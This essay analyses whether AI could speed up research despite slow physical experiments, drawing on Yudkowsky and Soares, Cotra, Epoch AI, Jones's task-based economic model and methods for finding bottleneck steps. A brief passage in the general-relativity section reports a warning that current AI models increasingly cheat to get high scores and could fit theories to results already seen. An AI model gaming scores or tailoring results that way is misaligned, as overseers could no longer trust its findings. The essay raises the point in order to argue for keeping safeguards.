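In fields that do need experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make each one much more informative. If laboratory time were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. People whose desk work AI had taken over could move into laboratories and run more experiments, until robots took over that work too.

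Whether MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold allowance is enough depends on whether more thinking keeps increasing what scientists learn from each experiment. If every tenfold increase in thinking doubled what they learned, the ten-millionfold increase in the conservative scenario would make each experiment 128 times as informative, and existing laboratories would be more than sufficient. But if even perfect design and analysis could only triple what an experiment reveals, tenfold progress would require more than three times as many experiments, no matter how much more thinking was available. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume their factor of ten and don't derive it from evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

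Even in the less favourable case, laboratories could run more than three times as many experiments by the end of a decade if capacity grew by about 13% a year. That is fast growth for an industry, but a government or company that expected large returns might well pay for it. The extra capacity would help least where each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

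## The view that better thinking can get around slow experiments

More laboratories don't help much when each experiment has to wait for the last one, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good enough reasoner could often make do with fewer or quicker experiments. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they grant that even minds thinking a thousand times faster than people would sometimes have to wait for a result. But they expect the need for experiments to slow AI much less than most people assume, and they list six ways that thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed.

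### Six ways to save experiments

One way to get around slow experiments is to find the answer in existing data. Yudkowsky and Soares point to AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation, which avoids thousands of falls by real robots. This works because engineers understand the mechanics well enough to write a good simulator. Biologists can't yet write one for most of what happens in a cell.

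Better thinking might also lead to a faster test. Astronomers waited for a solar eclipse to check Einstein's theory of gravity, for example. A civilisation that already had spaceflight could have checked it in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites, though one without satellites would have had to build them first.

A third method replaces one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If each quick test is right 70% of the time and the tests err independently, the majority result of 25 tests will be right about 98% of the time. Repetition doesn't remove an error that all the tests share, so a drug can work in 25 experiments on mice and still do nothing for people.

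Researchers can also combine several tests in one and work out the individual results afterwards. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A chemist could give each compound a ten-digit binary number and make ten mixtures, the first containing every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's number are 1, so ten tests run at the same time replace a thousand. If several compounds work, or some cancel others out, the results are much harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares think a very fast mind would gladly accept harder analysis in exchange for fewer tests. But ten yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, however clever the person or machine reading them.

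The fifth method is to build faster apparatus. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one by one, an AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make them all. It might also design a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, which would be much quicker than sending them through human technicians. Neither bacterium exists, and inventing them would take experiments at the old speed. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished early after its researchers improved their equipment and methods.

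The last method is to skip the test and build something that works whichever answer is right. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers programmed the GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Doctors do something similar when they prescribe a broad-spectrum antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the infection. This works well when one product can cover all the likely answers, but it fails if the right answer is one nobody considered.

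Yudkowsky and Soares compare software with space probes as evidence that people already replace experiments with thought. Software engineers often write something that half works and then fix it, because changes are easy to try. Launching a probe is expensive, so its engineers work hard to get it right beforehand, and they give it general-purpose instruments that can run experiments nobody had thought of at launch. But much of that work consists of tests on the ground, in vacuum chambers and on shaking tables, so the engineers are partly replacing expensive tests with cheaper ones rather than with thought.

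### General relativity before the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares's main case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. During the total eclipse of 29 May 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the Sun and found that its gravity bent their light by the amount Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that waiting for this result did not delay real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right. The theory explained a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got slightly wrong. Scientists gave Einstein less credit for this because they already knew about the shift when he proposed the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares see the practice of counting only new observations as a crutch for people who are prone to hindsight bias and sometimes cheat.

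Yudkowsky and Soares put the wait for eclipse measurements at eight years, which is correct only if one counts from 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction of how far light would bend. That figure was half the one he reached with the finished theory in 1915. He corrected it by thinking, without waiting for an eclipse, which supports their view. But anyone who had relied on the 1911 figure would have been wrong by a factor of two.

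Before Einstein, Mercury's orbit had also misled a very good reasoner, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. He had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. He then proposed another planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but that planet doesn't exist. His reasoning looked equally sound in both cases. Perhaps a better thinker would have arrived at relativity instead, but Einstein built on discoveries about light and electricity that physicists made after Le Verrier had proposed his second planet.

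Biology is a harder case than gravity. General relativity has very few adjustable quantities, and astronomers had long measured the planets' orbits precisely. The effect of a drug depends on a huge number of facts about the body, many of which nobody has recorded. Old data can settle a question only if they fit one answer better than the others, and dozens of drug candidates may fit everything biologists know. Amodei notes that particle physics now has the same problem. A regulator who approves a drug also has to be right about that particular molecule, because a mistake could hurt patients, whereas nobody would have been hurt if physicists had accepted relativity in 1916 and turned out to be wrong.

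Engineering falls somewhere between the two. Engineers know the physics well enough to simulate a bridge or a computer chip in detail before anyone builds it, but production often depends on knowledge nobody has written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know the settings that keep a particular machine running. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, replies that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge by then because doing so is profitable. Otherwise, she argues, AI will be able to work it out from textbooks and by trial and error. But trial and error is experiment, so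 her second reply gets around slow experiments only if AI needs far fewer tries than people do.

The risk of cheating is also a reason to keep the rule about new observations for AI. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Such a model could easily tailor a theory to results it had already seen, and a new measurement would be the simplest way to catch it.

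### Whether anyone can rule out a way round

Some commenters on Amodei's essay objected more generally that AI could put many times more thought into a problem than our whole civilisation has spent on any topic. They accepted that some of his limits might be hard ones, but didn't see how anyone could be confident that most of them had no way round. One commenter added that nanotechnology, if physically possible, would remove the limit on the rate of experiments, and that failing that, humanoid robots could run experiments at least ten times faster than people do.

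Amodei's essay leaves out nanotechnology because he wants to avoid a "sci-fi" tone, not because he thinks the technology is impossible. He says that tone leads people to take the claims less seriously.

The objection is a good answer to anyone certain that the physical steps can't be shortened, but it gives much less support to a forecast that they will be. A project usually has several limits, and under Amdahl's law any one that remains can take up most of the time. If a project had five limits and AI had an independent, even chance of getting around each, the chance of getting around all five would be about 3%. Treating the limits as independent is too pessimistic, because an AI able to solve one would probably be good at solving the others. Still, a forecast of very fast progress needs reasons to expect that AI will get around nearly all of them, beyond the fact that nobody can rule it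 out.

### Cotra's forecast

Cotra goes further than Amodei. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will invent technologies, including more powerful successors to themselves, radically faster than people could. A year or two into this process, she thinks, they will probably have spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, which builds things by controlling individual molecules.

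In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring such forecasts by how many years of progress in batteries, materials, robots and other physical technology would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work. A year of progress here means the average yearly improvement over the past 20 years or so. On what she calls the classic fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. On the slower view, AI can't improve so quickly until machines also do the physical work of making chips and power plants. Even on this view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects most people who aren't worried about AI expect research to go only modestly faster, or merely to avoid slowing down.

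Once AI does AI research better without people than with them, Cotra expects it to learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories. She writes in another Planned Obsolescence post that automating the production of AI would then mainly require deploying it widely and making enough robots and other machines for it to control. In a Planned Obsolescence post from January 2026, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Her reason is that the industry is lightly regulated and already automating itself as fast as it can.

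She was more cautious about dates in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. She said there was a "pretty good chance" that the world would see 10,000 years of progress by 2050. Progress would still average 400 times today's pace, compared with Amodei's factor of ten for biology.

Most of this argument is about making more of what already exists, such as chip factories and power plants, and the open question is how soon machines can run them alone. Nobody has built a near-light-speed spacecraft or a general-purpose molecular factory, so AI would have to invent them first. Cotra expects that by the time AI production would go faster without people, machines will also beat people at practically any measurable physical task. But an AI could be much better than people at developing such a spacecraft and still need 50 years to do it.

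### The missing half

Epoch AI objects to this gap in its July 2026 essay. It divides the fast view into two claims. The first is that AI will improve extremely quickly once it has automated AI research, and Epoch AI finds this quite plausible. Christiano and Wiblin also expect much faster gains within a year or two for this reason. The second claim is that enough of these very capable AIs could build radical technologies in a couple of years, which assumes that what mainly holds such technologies back is a shortage of brilliant workers. Forecasters have studied the first claim closely, but have hardly ever worked out how hard any particular technology is to build. Epoch AI calls this the missing half of the debate and proposes a procedure for filling it:

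1. Pick a specific technology and define it concretely. Epoch AI's example is a probe that lands in a new star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what AI is available. An analyst might assume systems that can replace any remote worker, each running on one high-end chip, or might specify how many there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
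3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

An analyst can then change the assumptions in the second step and see how much the estimate changes. If making the AIs a hundred times faster barely shortens the estimated time, something other than thinking is limiting the speed of development.

One of the three objections Epoch AI answers is that people have already done this kind of analysis. It replies that some of them forecast economic growth, which may be little help in predicting when a given technology will arrive. Others point to fast-breeding organisms such as fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. These examples show that physical things can grow very quickly, but they are weak evidence about machines. The nearest existing work is exploratory engineering, in which researchers use known physics to plan a future technology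 in detail. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for example, started from a published design for a self-copying probe and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Such plans usually make no assumptions about AI. Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis that makes them, Damon Binder's study of solar power built by robots.

Others object that the future is too uncertain for such work. Epoch AI responds that theorists described space rockets and communications satellites decades before anyone built them, though it admits that it picked successful examples. It adds that the task is easier than ordinary forecasting, because an analyst has to find a plausible route to the technology, not predict when it will exist. This is only partly convincing, because the third step requires estimating a duration, and a route on paper doesn't show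 how many prototypes will fail.

The remaining objection is that nobody can model a mind far smarter than any person. Epoch AI suggests modelling a weaker one, such as a billion AIs that each match top human experts. If those could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter AIs could too. If they couldn't, smarter AIs might still succeed, but the result would at least show what they would have to do differently. It would also cast doubt on the assumption that enough intelligence can build anything, which even AI companies don't all share. Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes a Google DeepMind paper warning that superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing or build nanobots.

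### What would count for or against the fast view

General arguments have done little to settle the matter. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra says each side has a theory of why the other is wrong. People who expect slow change remember that enthusiasts predicted a boom from earlier inventions, including television and the computer, yet growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year. People who expect fast change think the others assume bottlenecks without examining them. When they examine a particular bottleneck, it seems to lower the peak speed but still leave growth far above 2%. Cotra would start by measuring how much AI speeds up software and AI research, but that bears mostly on the first half of the argument.

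The second half of this view, that better thinking can replace experiments, needs evidence from work on physical things. If it is right, projects of similar difficulty should need fewer rounds of testing as AI improves, and more designs should work the first time. The strongest evidence would come from fields with little existing data, where AI can't simply be repeating what past experiments found. If AI did a thousand times more thinking on each project and the number of rounds hardly fell, that would count heavily against Yudkowsky and Soares. AI's recent successes in mathematics aren't evidence either way, because a proof needs no experiment.

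Epoch AI's procedure could test Cotra's forecast before anyone builds anything. Suppose an analyst found that molecular nanotechnology required 40 month-long experiments, each depending on the one before. The experiments alone would take more than three years, which is too long for Cotra's forecast. Defenders of the fast view would then have to name the experiments that AI could skip, combine or shorten, and explain how.

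## How much the whole speeds up when only some tasks do

Economists estimate how much AI would speed up research in general, rather than in one technology, by treating research as a set of tasks and calculating what happens to the whole when machines improve at some of them. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built such a model to answer Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence. The answer depends on how many research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

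### Tasks and averages

Jones starts from an outcome, Z, that researchers want to improve, such as the survival of patients with a certain cancer. Improving it takes many tasks, and people can do all of them. Machines can do some, and a laboratory uses a machine whenever it gets more done per dollar than a person would. "Machines" covers AI and every other kind of research equipment, from microscopes to particle accelerators. The formula is:

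rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of a single task, and ζ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. Complementarity, θ, determines what kind of average the last part of the formula is. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and a machine raises one output to a million.

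| θ | Kind of average | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | About 500,000 |
| 0 | Geometric | 1,000 |
| −1 | Harmonic | Just under 2 |
| −∞ | The smaller of the two | 1 |

With an ordinary average, a surplus on one task makes up for a shortage on the other. The lower θ is, the more the weaker task counts. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so the weaker task caps the whole.

When θ is −1, the average is the harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of the reciprocals. Amdahl's law is the harmonic mean of the old and new speeds, weighted by the share of the work that runs at each.

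### Better machines at the same tasks

Official statistics for the United States and other rich countries put wages at about two thirds of research spending, which leaves a third for everything else. Suppose θ is −1 and machines become k times better at the tasks they already do. If laboratories then divide a fixed budget as well as they can, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s × (1 − 1/√k))²

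where s is the share of spending that went to machines at the start, here one third. Machines that are ten times better raise the rate of progress about 1.68 times. Machines that are a hundred times better raise it 2.04 times, and infinitely good ones 2.25 times.

When only a third of the work speeds up, Amdahl's law caps the overall speedup at 1.5. Jones gets 2.25 because he lets laboratories move money from machines to people. Once the machine tasks cost next to nothing, they no longer hold up the rest, which gives the factor of 1.5. The third of the budget that used to pay for machines can then pay for 50% more people to work on the remaining tasks, which gives a second factor of 1.5. This second factor matters a great deal for physical steps because it appears only where more money buys faster work.

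Much of the non-labour third has little to do with AI, since it covers buildings, materials and laboratory instruments. If AI does half of the non-labour tasks and the rest stay as they are, even infinitely good AI multiplies the rate of progress by only 1.44. Jones thinks an increase of that size would still matter enormously. If productivity growth rose by about the same ratio, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be roughly 50 times today's instead of about 15 times.

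### Machines that take over more tasks

AI also takes over tasks that people used to do. Jones supposes that machines start with half of all research tasks and then take over some fraction of the human half. With infinitely capable machines and θ at −1, the ceiling is 1 divided by the square of the share of the original budget that paid for the tasks people still do. If AI takes over 25% of human tasks, the tasks left to people accounted for half of the original budget, so the ceiling is 4. The ceiling rises to 9 at 50% and 225 at 90%.

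His general formula also gives results for less extreme machines. In the table, "no better than now" means that machines' average advantage over people is the same on the new tasks as on their old ones.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines no better than now | Machines 10 times better | Machines infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
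| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |

Machines that are ten times better and do 90% of today's human tasks would speed up progress more than infinitely good machines that do half of them. Jones therefore concludes that how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few. But the gain from handing over more tasks also depends on how good the machines are. If today's machines took over every human task without improving, progress would speed up 2.25 times, the same as if they became infinitely good without taking over any. If machines were only just cheaper than people for the same work, handing them all the tasks would gain nothing.

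Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up in biology. With θ at −1, that is impossible until AI takes over slightly more than half of human research tasks. If AI takes over 60% of the tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times better to reach a tenfold speed-up, and if it takes over 80%, about ten times better. If most human research tasks can't be done on a computer, even millions of superhuman AI systems would fall short of Amodei's forecast.

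In Hebenstreit and colleagues' survey, cognitive tasks took nearly three quarters of project time. If AI could take over three quarters of human tasks, the ceiling on the speed-up would be 36, well above the ten that Amodei forecasts. But this ceiling, like those of 4, 9 and 225, assumes that every machine in the laboratory becomes infinitely good. If half of non-labour spending, which is a sixth of today's budget, goes on things AI can't improve, the ceiling drops from 36 to 9, just below Amodei's forecast. If AI could take over 90% of tasks, the same limit would lower the ceiling from 225 to about 18. These figures are only a rough illustration, because a share of project time isn't the same as a share of tasks.

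### How low θ is

These results depend heavily on θ. When infinitely good machines do 90% of human tasks, the ceiling is 225, but it would be 3,375 if θ were −½, 58 if θ were −2, and 15 with the lowest possible θ.

Jones takes his figure of −1 from a 2019 study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They fitted a similar formula separately to hundreds of fields of science and technology, and found θ below zero in all of them and close to −1 in the median field. The study measured differences between people, not between machines. Jones argues that the same principles apply to both, but they may not, because a weak co-author can spoil a paper that a strong one would have got right, whereas a slow laboratory test usually just delays the result. Co-authors might therefore complement each other more, or less, than an AI system and an incubator do.

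In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Inverting a large matrix by hand for a single statistical analysis would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. He makes the same point about telescopes and about AlphaFold, which transformed one task in drug design without speeding up the whole process very much.

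This is good evidence that θ isn't well above zero, because if it were, an improvement of that size would have produced explosive progress. It is much less useful for distinguishing −½ from −2. Suppose arithmetic once took 10% of economists' research budgets. Making it free would have sped up economics by at most 37% if θ were −½ and 17% if θ were −2, and nobody measures progress in economics closely enough to tell these apart.

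New tasks might also partly explain why progress was slow after one tool improved greatly. Bronwyn Hall, an economist who commented on the model, found that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics while people's share of such tasks stayed high. Jones suggests that new tools may create new work for people, which his formula leaves out.

A simpler argument is that if a single faulty part can destroy a rocket, no amount of excellent work on the other parts will make up for it, so θ can't be above zero. Jones proposes measuring θ more directly with experiments that vary how well individual tasks are done and record the effect on the final result. Researchers could vary AI's contribution in such an experiment, which would remove the main weakness of the 2019 estimate.

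### Money and the calendar

Jones calculates progress per dollar of research spending, which can rise without any product arriving sooner. Blekhman points out that making tasks that take 5% of a project's time 100 times faster saves slightly less than 5% of that time. If the same tasks took 5% of the budget, the formula with θ at −1 would give about 10% more progress per dollar. The extra gain comes from spending the freed money on the slower tasks.

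In the case with a ceiling of 225, this matters far more. Laboratories would have to put 15 times as many people on the remaining human tasks, all as productive as the current staff. That is imaginable for some work, such as recruiting patients at 15 times as many hospitals, but more staff wouldn't shorten the years of follow-up. If extra money couldn't speed up the remaining tasks at all, the ceiling would be 15 instead of 225.

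Jones also assumes that the extra staff could be hired at today's wages, because he holds wages and prices fixed. He considers that a reasonable starting point, since research makes up only about 3% of the economy. But the market for people who can run an animal facility or a clinical trial is much smaller than the whole economy, and AI would lead every laboratory to want more of them at the same time. Their wages would rise, so each budget would buy less of their work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people could move from desk research into laboratories, which would ease the shortage only as fast as they could retrain.

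The tables also show only the immediate speed-up from a sudden improvement in AI, with everything else staying the same. For outcomes such as income per person, Jones expects better AI to have a larger effect at first than later, because ideas get harder to find. Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth formula, if research became 2.25 times as productive once and AI then stopped improving, after ten years technology would be advancing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have, and after twenty years about 1.4 times as fast. AI would have to keep improving or taking over new tasks to keep the pace up.

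### The double bottleneck

Even if research in one field became ten times as fast, the economy as a whole might not speed up as much. Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. Spending tends to shift towards industries whose productivity hardly improves, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Health is similar because people depend on several organs at once. A cure for cancer would extend many lives, but a large increase in lifespan would also require progress against heart disease, dementia and much else.

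This weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that fast fields can make up for slow ones. Suppose half of the economy doubles its normal rate of progress for a decade while the other half becomes infinitely productive. If the two halves combine as a harmonic mean and everyone stays in the same job, productivity grows about 2.6-fold, less than the 3.5-fold growth of a normal century. But if everyone in the fast half moves into the slow half, productivity grows about 5-fold, more than in a normal century. So their forecast is still possible with the double bottleneck, but it depends on a huge movement of workers within ten years.

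*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) reports two more cautious results for the whole economy. Charles Jones estimates that infinite automation of all cognitive labour, which accounts for about a third of national income, would raise output by only 50%, matching the ceiling of 1.5 from Amdahl's law. In his model with Christopher Tonetti, automation eventually speeds up growth, but output is just 4% above its usual path after 20 years and 19% above after 40.

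### When a better design saves a test

Jones's formula can't directly represent one task making another unnecessary. All the tasks stay on the list, and people or machines have to do some of each. An analyst could enter the tests that a better design saves as an improvement in testing, but would first have to guess how many tests it saves. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with their critics about that number, so an analyst can't use the formula to settle the dispute.

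Agrawal and colleagues are economists who model research as a search, and in their model better thinking does reduce the number of tests. Their example is a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein. The team needs a question, then an idea about what kind of molecule might work, then specific designs, and finally tests. The productivity of each scientist is a product of four terms:

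productivity = α × β × γ × δ

The first two terms measure how readily the team finds a question and an idea. The third, γ, is the chance that a tested design succeeds, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. If one design in 1,000 works, the team should expect to run about 1,000 tests to find it. An AI system that raises the success rate to one in 100 cuts that to about 100 tests, so the team makes ten times as many discoveries per scientist even though each test takes as long as before.

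Because the terms multiply, a tenfold gain in any one of them is a tenfold gain for the whole, and there is no ceiling like the one in Jones's model. But gains in γ are limited because it is a probability and can't exceed 1. About 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials, so perfect prediction could produce at most ten times as many successes from the same number of trials. For a machine part that passes its tests half the time, perfect prediction could at most double the successes. Better prediction therefore helps most where nearly everything fails, such as in the early search for a molecule.

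The multiplication applies to success rates, not to speed. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) credits AI with cutting circuit layout in chip design from months to hours, while fabrication yield and reliability testing remain bottlenecks. Faster layout takes some months off the project once, as Amdahl's law predicts. It reduces the number of fabrication runs only if the layouts are also better and more chips work.

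Agrawal and colleagues also assume that parts of research will still need human judgement for about ten years. If AI acquired that judgement sooner, teams would find questions and ideas more easily and choose better designs, but this alone wouldn't let a scientist run more tests a week. Their simplifying assumption that the team has enough scientists to run every test it wants, so designs never wait in a queue, matters more for physical steps.

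Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, describe conditions under which better predictions make success more likely and searches shorter, but they warn that the gains may not appear without significant investment in testing capacity. In *Superhuman Science* (2022), they show that better predictions can raise or lower demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation. A team that wants a single molecule can stop as soon as it finds one, so better predictions mean fewer tests. But a company with thousands of ideas that each seemed too unlikely to test may find that hundreds are now worth testing, and so run more tests than before.

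Some evidence supports the second effect. A 2024 study by Cavalli, cited by Agrawal and colleagues, found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to check and interpret its predictions. This pattern may not hold for drug trials or factories. But if companies respond in the same way, they will need more testing capacity even as each discovery takes fewer tests.

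## How to tell which step limits progress

A company that thinks it needs more testing capacity can check before building another laboratory by studying its schedule, comparing the gains from speeding up each stage, counting its failures, or looking for work that is piling up. Economists can also study what happens when one stage suddenly becomes cheap across a whole field, and AI researchers have begun to list the tasks in their own work and rate how well AI does them. These methods often give different answers for the same project, partly because some measure how soon a product arrives and others how many products a budget can fund.

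### Time on the critical path

Project managers list every task, how long it takes and which other tasks must finish first. The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, and its length is the shortest time in which the project can finish. A task off that chain has some slack, so it can run late without delaying the project.

The hypothetical product from earlier took two years to design, one to make, five to test and one to get approved. Suppose it also needs a factory that takes six years to build, and the company starts building as soon as it has a design. Building the factory is now the longest stage, but the factory will be ready at the end of year eight, a year before approval, so building it faster wouldn't get the product to market any sooner.

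Testing is on the critical path, but eliminating all five years of it would save only one year. Approval would come at the end of year four, and the company would then wait until the end of year eight for its factory. Instant design would save two years, because neither the tests nor work on the factory can start until the design is finished.

To tell which step limits progress in a real project, an analyst needs to know when each stage started and ended, and what it was waiting for. Total hours aren't enough. The Vienna team's survey, for example, doesn't show which cognitive tasks were holding up other work.

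Even a complete schedule can mislead. Two tasks scheduled for the same time may need the same technician, so one can't start until the other is finished. People also pad their estimates. And a schedule lists tests of a failed candidate as testing time, even though a better design might have made those tests unnecessary.

### Control coefficients

Another method is to speed up each stage in turn by the same small proportion and compare the results. Biochemists worked out the theory in the 1970s for the chains of reactions that make many substances in living cells, where each reaction is driven by its own enzyme. A step's control coefficient is the percentage change in the chain's output when that step becomes 1% more active. *Structural Control of Metabolic Flux* explains that the coefficients for any one output add up to one, which is why some biochemists treat each as a step's "share of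 control".

If testing in the nine-year project runs 1% faster, it takes about 4.95 years instead of five, and the whole project goes about 0.55% faster. For very small changes, the coefficient for testing is exactly 5/9, its share of the project's time, and the coefficient for design is 2/9. Adding the factory doesn't change these numbers, because a slightly faster factory would only stand idle for longer.

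| Stage | Length (years) | Years saved if it took no time | Control coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 2 | 2/9 |
| Making | 1 | 1 | 1/9 |
| Testing | 5 | 1 | 5/9 |
| Approval | 1 | 1 | 1/9 |
| Factory | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The factory is the longest stage, testing has the highest coefficient, and design offers the largest possible saving. A manager who can speed up any stage by a few per cent should choose testing. But coefficients hold only for small changes, so anyone asking what happens when AI makes a stage a hundred times faster needs the column of years saved. Even without the factory, using testing's coefficient of 5/9 to estimate the effect of doubling its speed would make the project 56% faster, when the true figure is 38%.

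Jones derives a similar result for spending. In his model, a 1% improvement in research machines raises the rate of progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending, or about a third of 1%. This formula is convenient because official statistics already record spending. But he warns that it overstates the effect of large improvements, because the machines' share of spending shrinks as the machines improve.

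The same percentage cut can be much harder to achieve at one stage than at another, and it may be impossible to shorten a corrosion test by even 1%. The coefficients add up to one only in a simple chain, where speeding up one stage doesn't affect the others. If an improvement in design also reduces the number of tests, design's coefficient is higher than 2/9 and the total is more than one.

The history of metabolic control analysis gives reason to doubt that every process has a single limiting step. Sauro (2024), in *50 Years of metabolic control analysis*, recalls that Kacser, one of the method's inventors, became interested because the mould *Neurospora* could lose 95% of an enzyme and look almost unchanged. *The return of metabolism* criticizes nearly all biochemistry textbooks for naming three rate-limiting steps in the breakdown of sugar, partly because cells regulate those steps so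 strongly. Strong regulation tends to reduce a step's control over the overall rate, since the cell counteracts any change. Managers could similarly mistake the stage they watch most closely for the one that limits progress.

Sauro goes further and says the idea of a rate-limiting step makes no logical sense. That is true if the term means a step that controls everything. But *Kinetic modelling of phospholipid synthesis in Plasmodium knowlesi unravels crucial steps*, a study of a malaria parasite, cites the chemists' official definition, which requires only that the step affect the overall rate more than any other does. The study adds that the term is useful when one step or a few have most of the influence. A project in which testing scores 5/9 fits that description fairly well, but one with five equal stages doesn't.

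### Attrition

Schedules and coefficients describe a project that succeeds, but most candidates for a new drug or material fail. An analyst can allow for this by recording how many candidates enter and leave each stage and what each one costs. Suppose it costs 10 to design a candidate and 100 to test it, and one candidate in ten succeeds. A company then spends 1,100 on ten candidates to get one success.

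| Change | Cost of one success |
|---|---|
| None | 1,100 |
| Free design | 1,000 |
| Testing at half the cost | 600 |
| Success rate doubled to two in ten | 550 |

Design accounts for only 9% of the spending, so making it free would save 9%. But designers also decide which candidates go into testing, so AI could save the company much more by improving the designs. If better design doubled the success rate, it would halve the cost of a success, even if each design cost as much as before.

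A success rate doesn't explain why the other candidates failed, though. A commentary in ProMarket points out that a drug can fail because the molecule is wrong or because the biological idea behind it is wrong, as when blocking a protein doesn't affect the disease. It argues that AI has largely solved the first problem but made little progress on the second. In the invented case, suppose three of the nine failures had the right idea and the wrong molecule. Perfect molecules would then raise the successes from one in ten to four in ten and cut the cost of each to 275. If only one of the nine had failed for that reason, the starting failure rate would be the same, but perfect molecules would yield only two successes, at 550 each.

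Companies can also raise their success rate without getting better at prediction, by testing only close copies of products that already work. A stage that rejects most candidates may be working well, because a cheap early test that stops bad candidates saves money on expensive later tests.

### Queues

The easiest method is often to look for backlogs, which requires only counting the work waiting at each stage and the work each stage finishes per month. If 60 designs are waiting and a laboratory tests five a month, a new design will wait a year. If more than five new designs arrive each month, the wait will keep growing, and speeding up design will lengthen it further.

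Work can pile up even where no physical step is involved. After OpenAI's model produced its 722 mathematical manuscripts, DeBardeleben notes, the limiting work became reviewing them, correcting them and converting the proofs into a form that a computer can check. He is careful not to treat activity earlier in the process as progress. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for each day of human work, and was running a record number of experiments per researcher. Those figures measure how much work was done, but not how much of it led to better AI.

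Some queues have little to do with capacity. A committee that meets four times a year will have a pile of applications before each meeting, even if it could handle twice as many. A severe shortage can also produce hardly any queue. For example, astronomers who expect to be refused telescope time may never apply.

A queue can also disappear because people skip the step. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect AI researchers to produce more code and experiments that need human review, and warn that companies may skip that review to save time or money. They propose recording what share of AI-generated work has defects, broken down by how closely people checked it. If the review queue shrinks while that share rises, the reviewers haven't caught up.

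Queues also don't reveal stages that are slow but have spare capacity, because these stages limit latency rather than throughput. For example, if a study has to follow patients for five years and hospitals can take everyone who volunteers, nobody waits to join, but the result still takes five years.

### Natural experiments

The methods described so far estimate what would happen if a stage became faster. Occasionally a stage does become much faster, for reasons unrelated to the projects that depend on it, and economists can observe the results.

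AlphaFold is the clearest recent case. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, an August 2026 article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that finding a protein's structure used to take months or years of expensive laboratory work. In July 2021, Google DeepMind made AlphaFold's predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins available for free, almost at once. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins that had no known structure before the release with proteins that already had one, for which a prediction added much less. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second.

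The effect seems to have stopped there. Hill and Stein found no evidence so far that early drug development had shifted toward the newly covered proteins, and Hill told Kellogg Insight that structure is "only one piece of a very large puzzle". Laboratories also kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, apparently using the predictions to aid that work rather than replace it.

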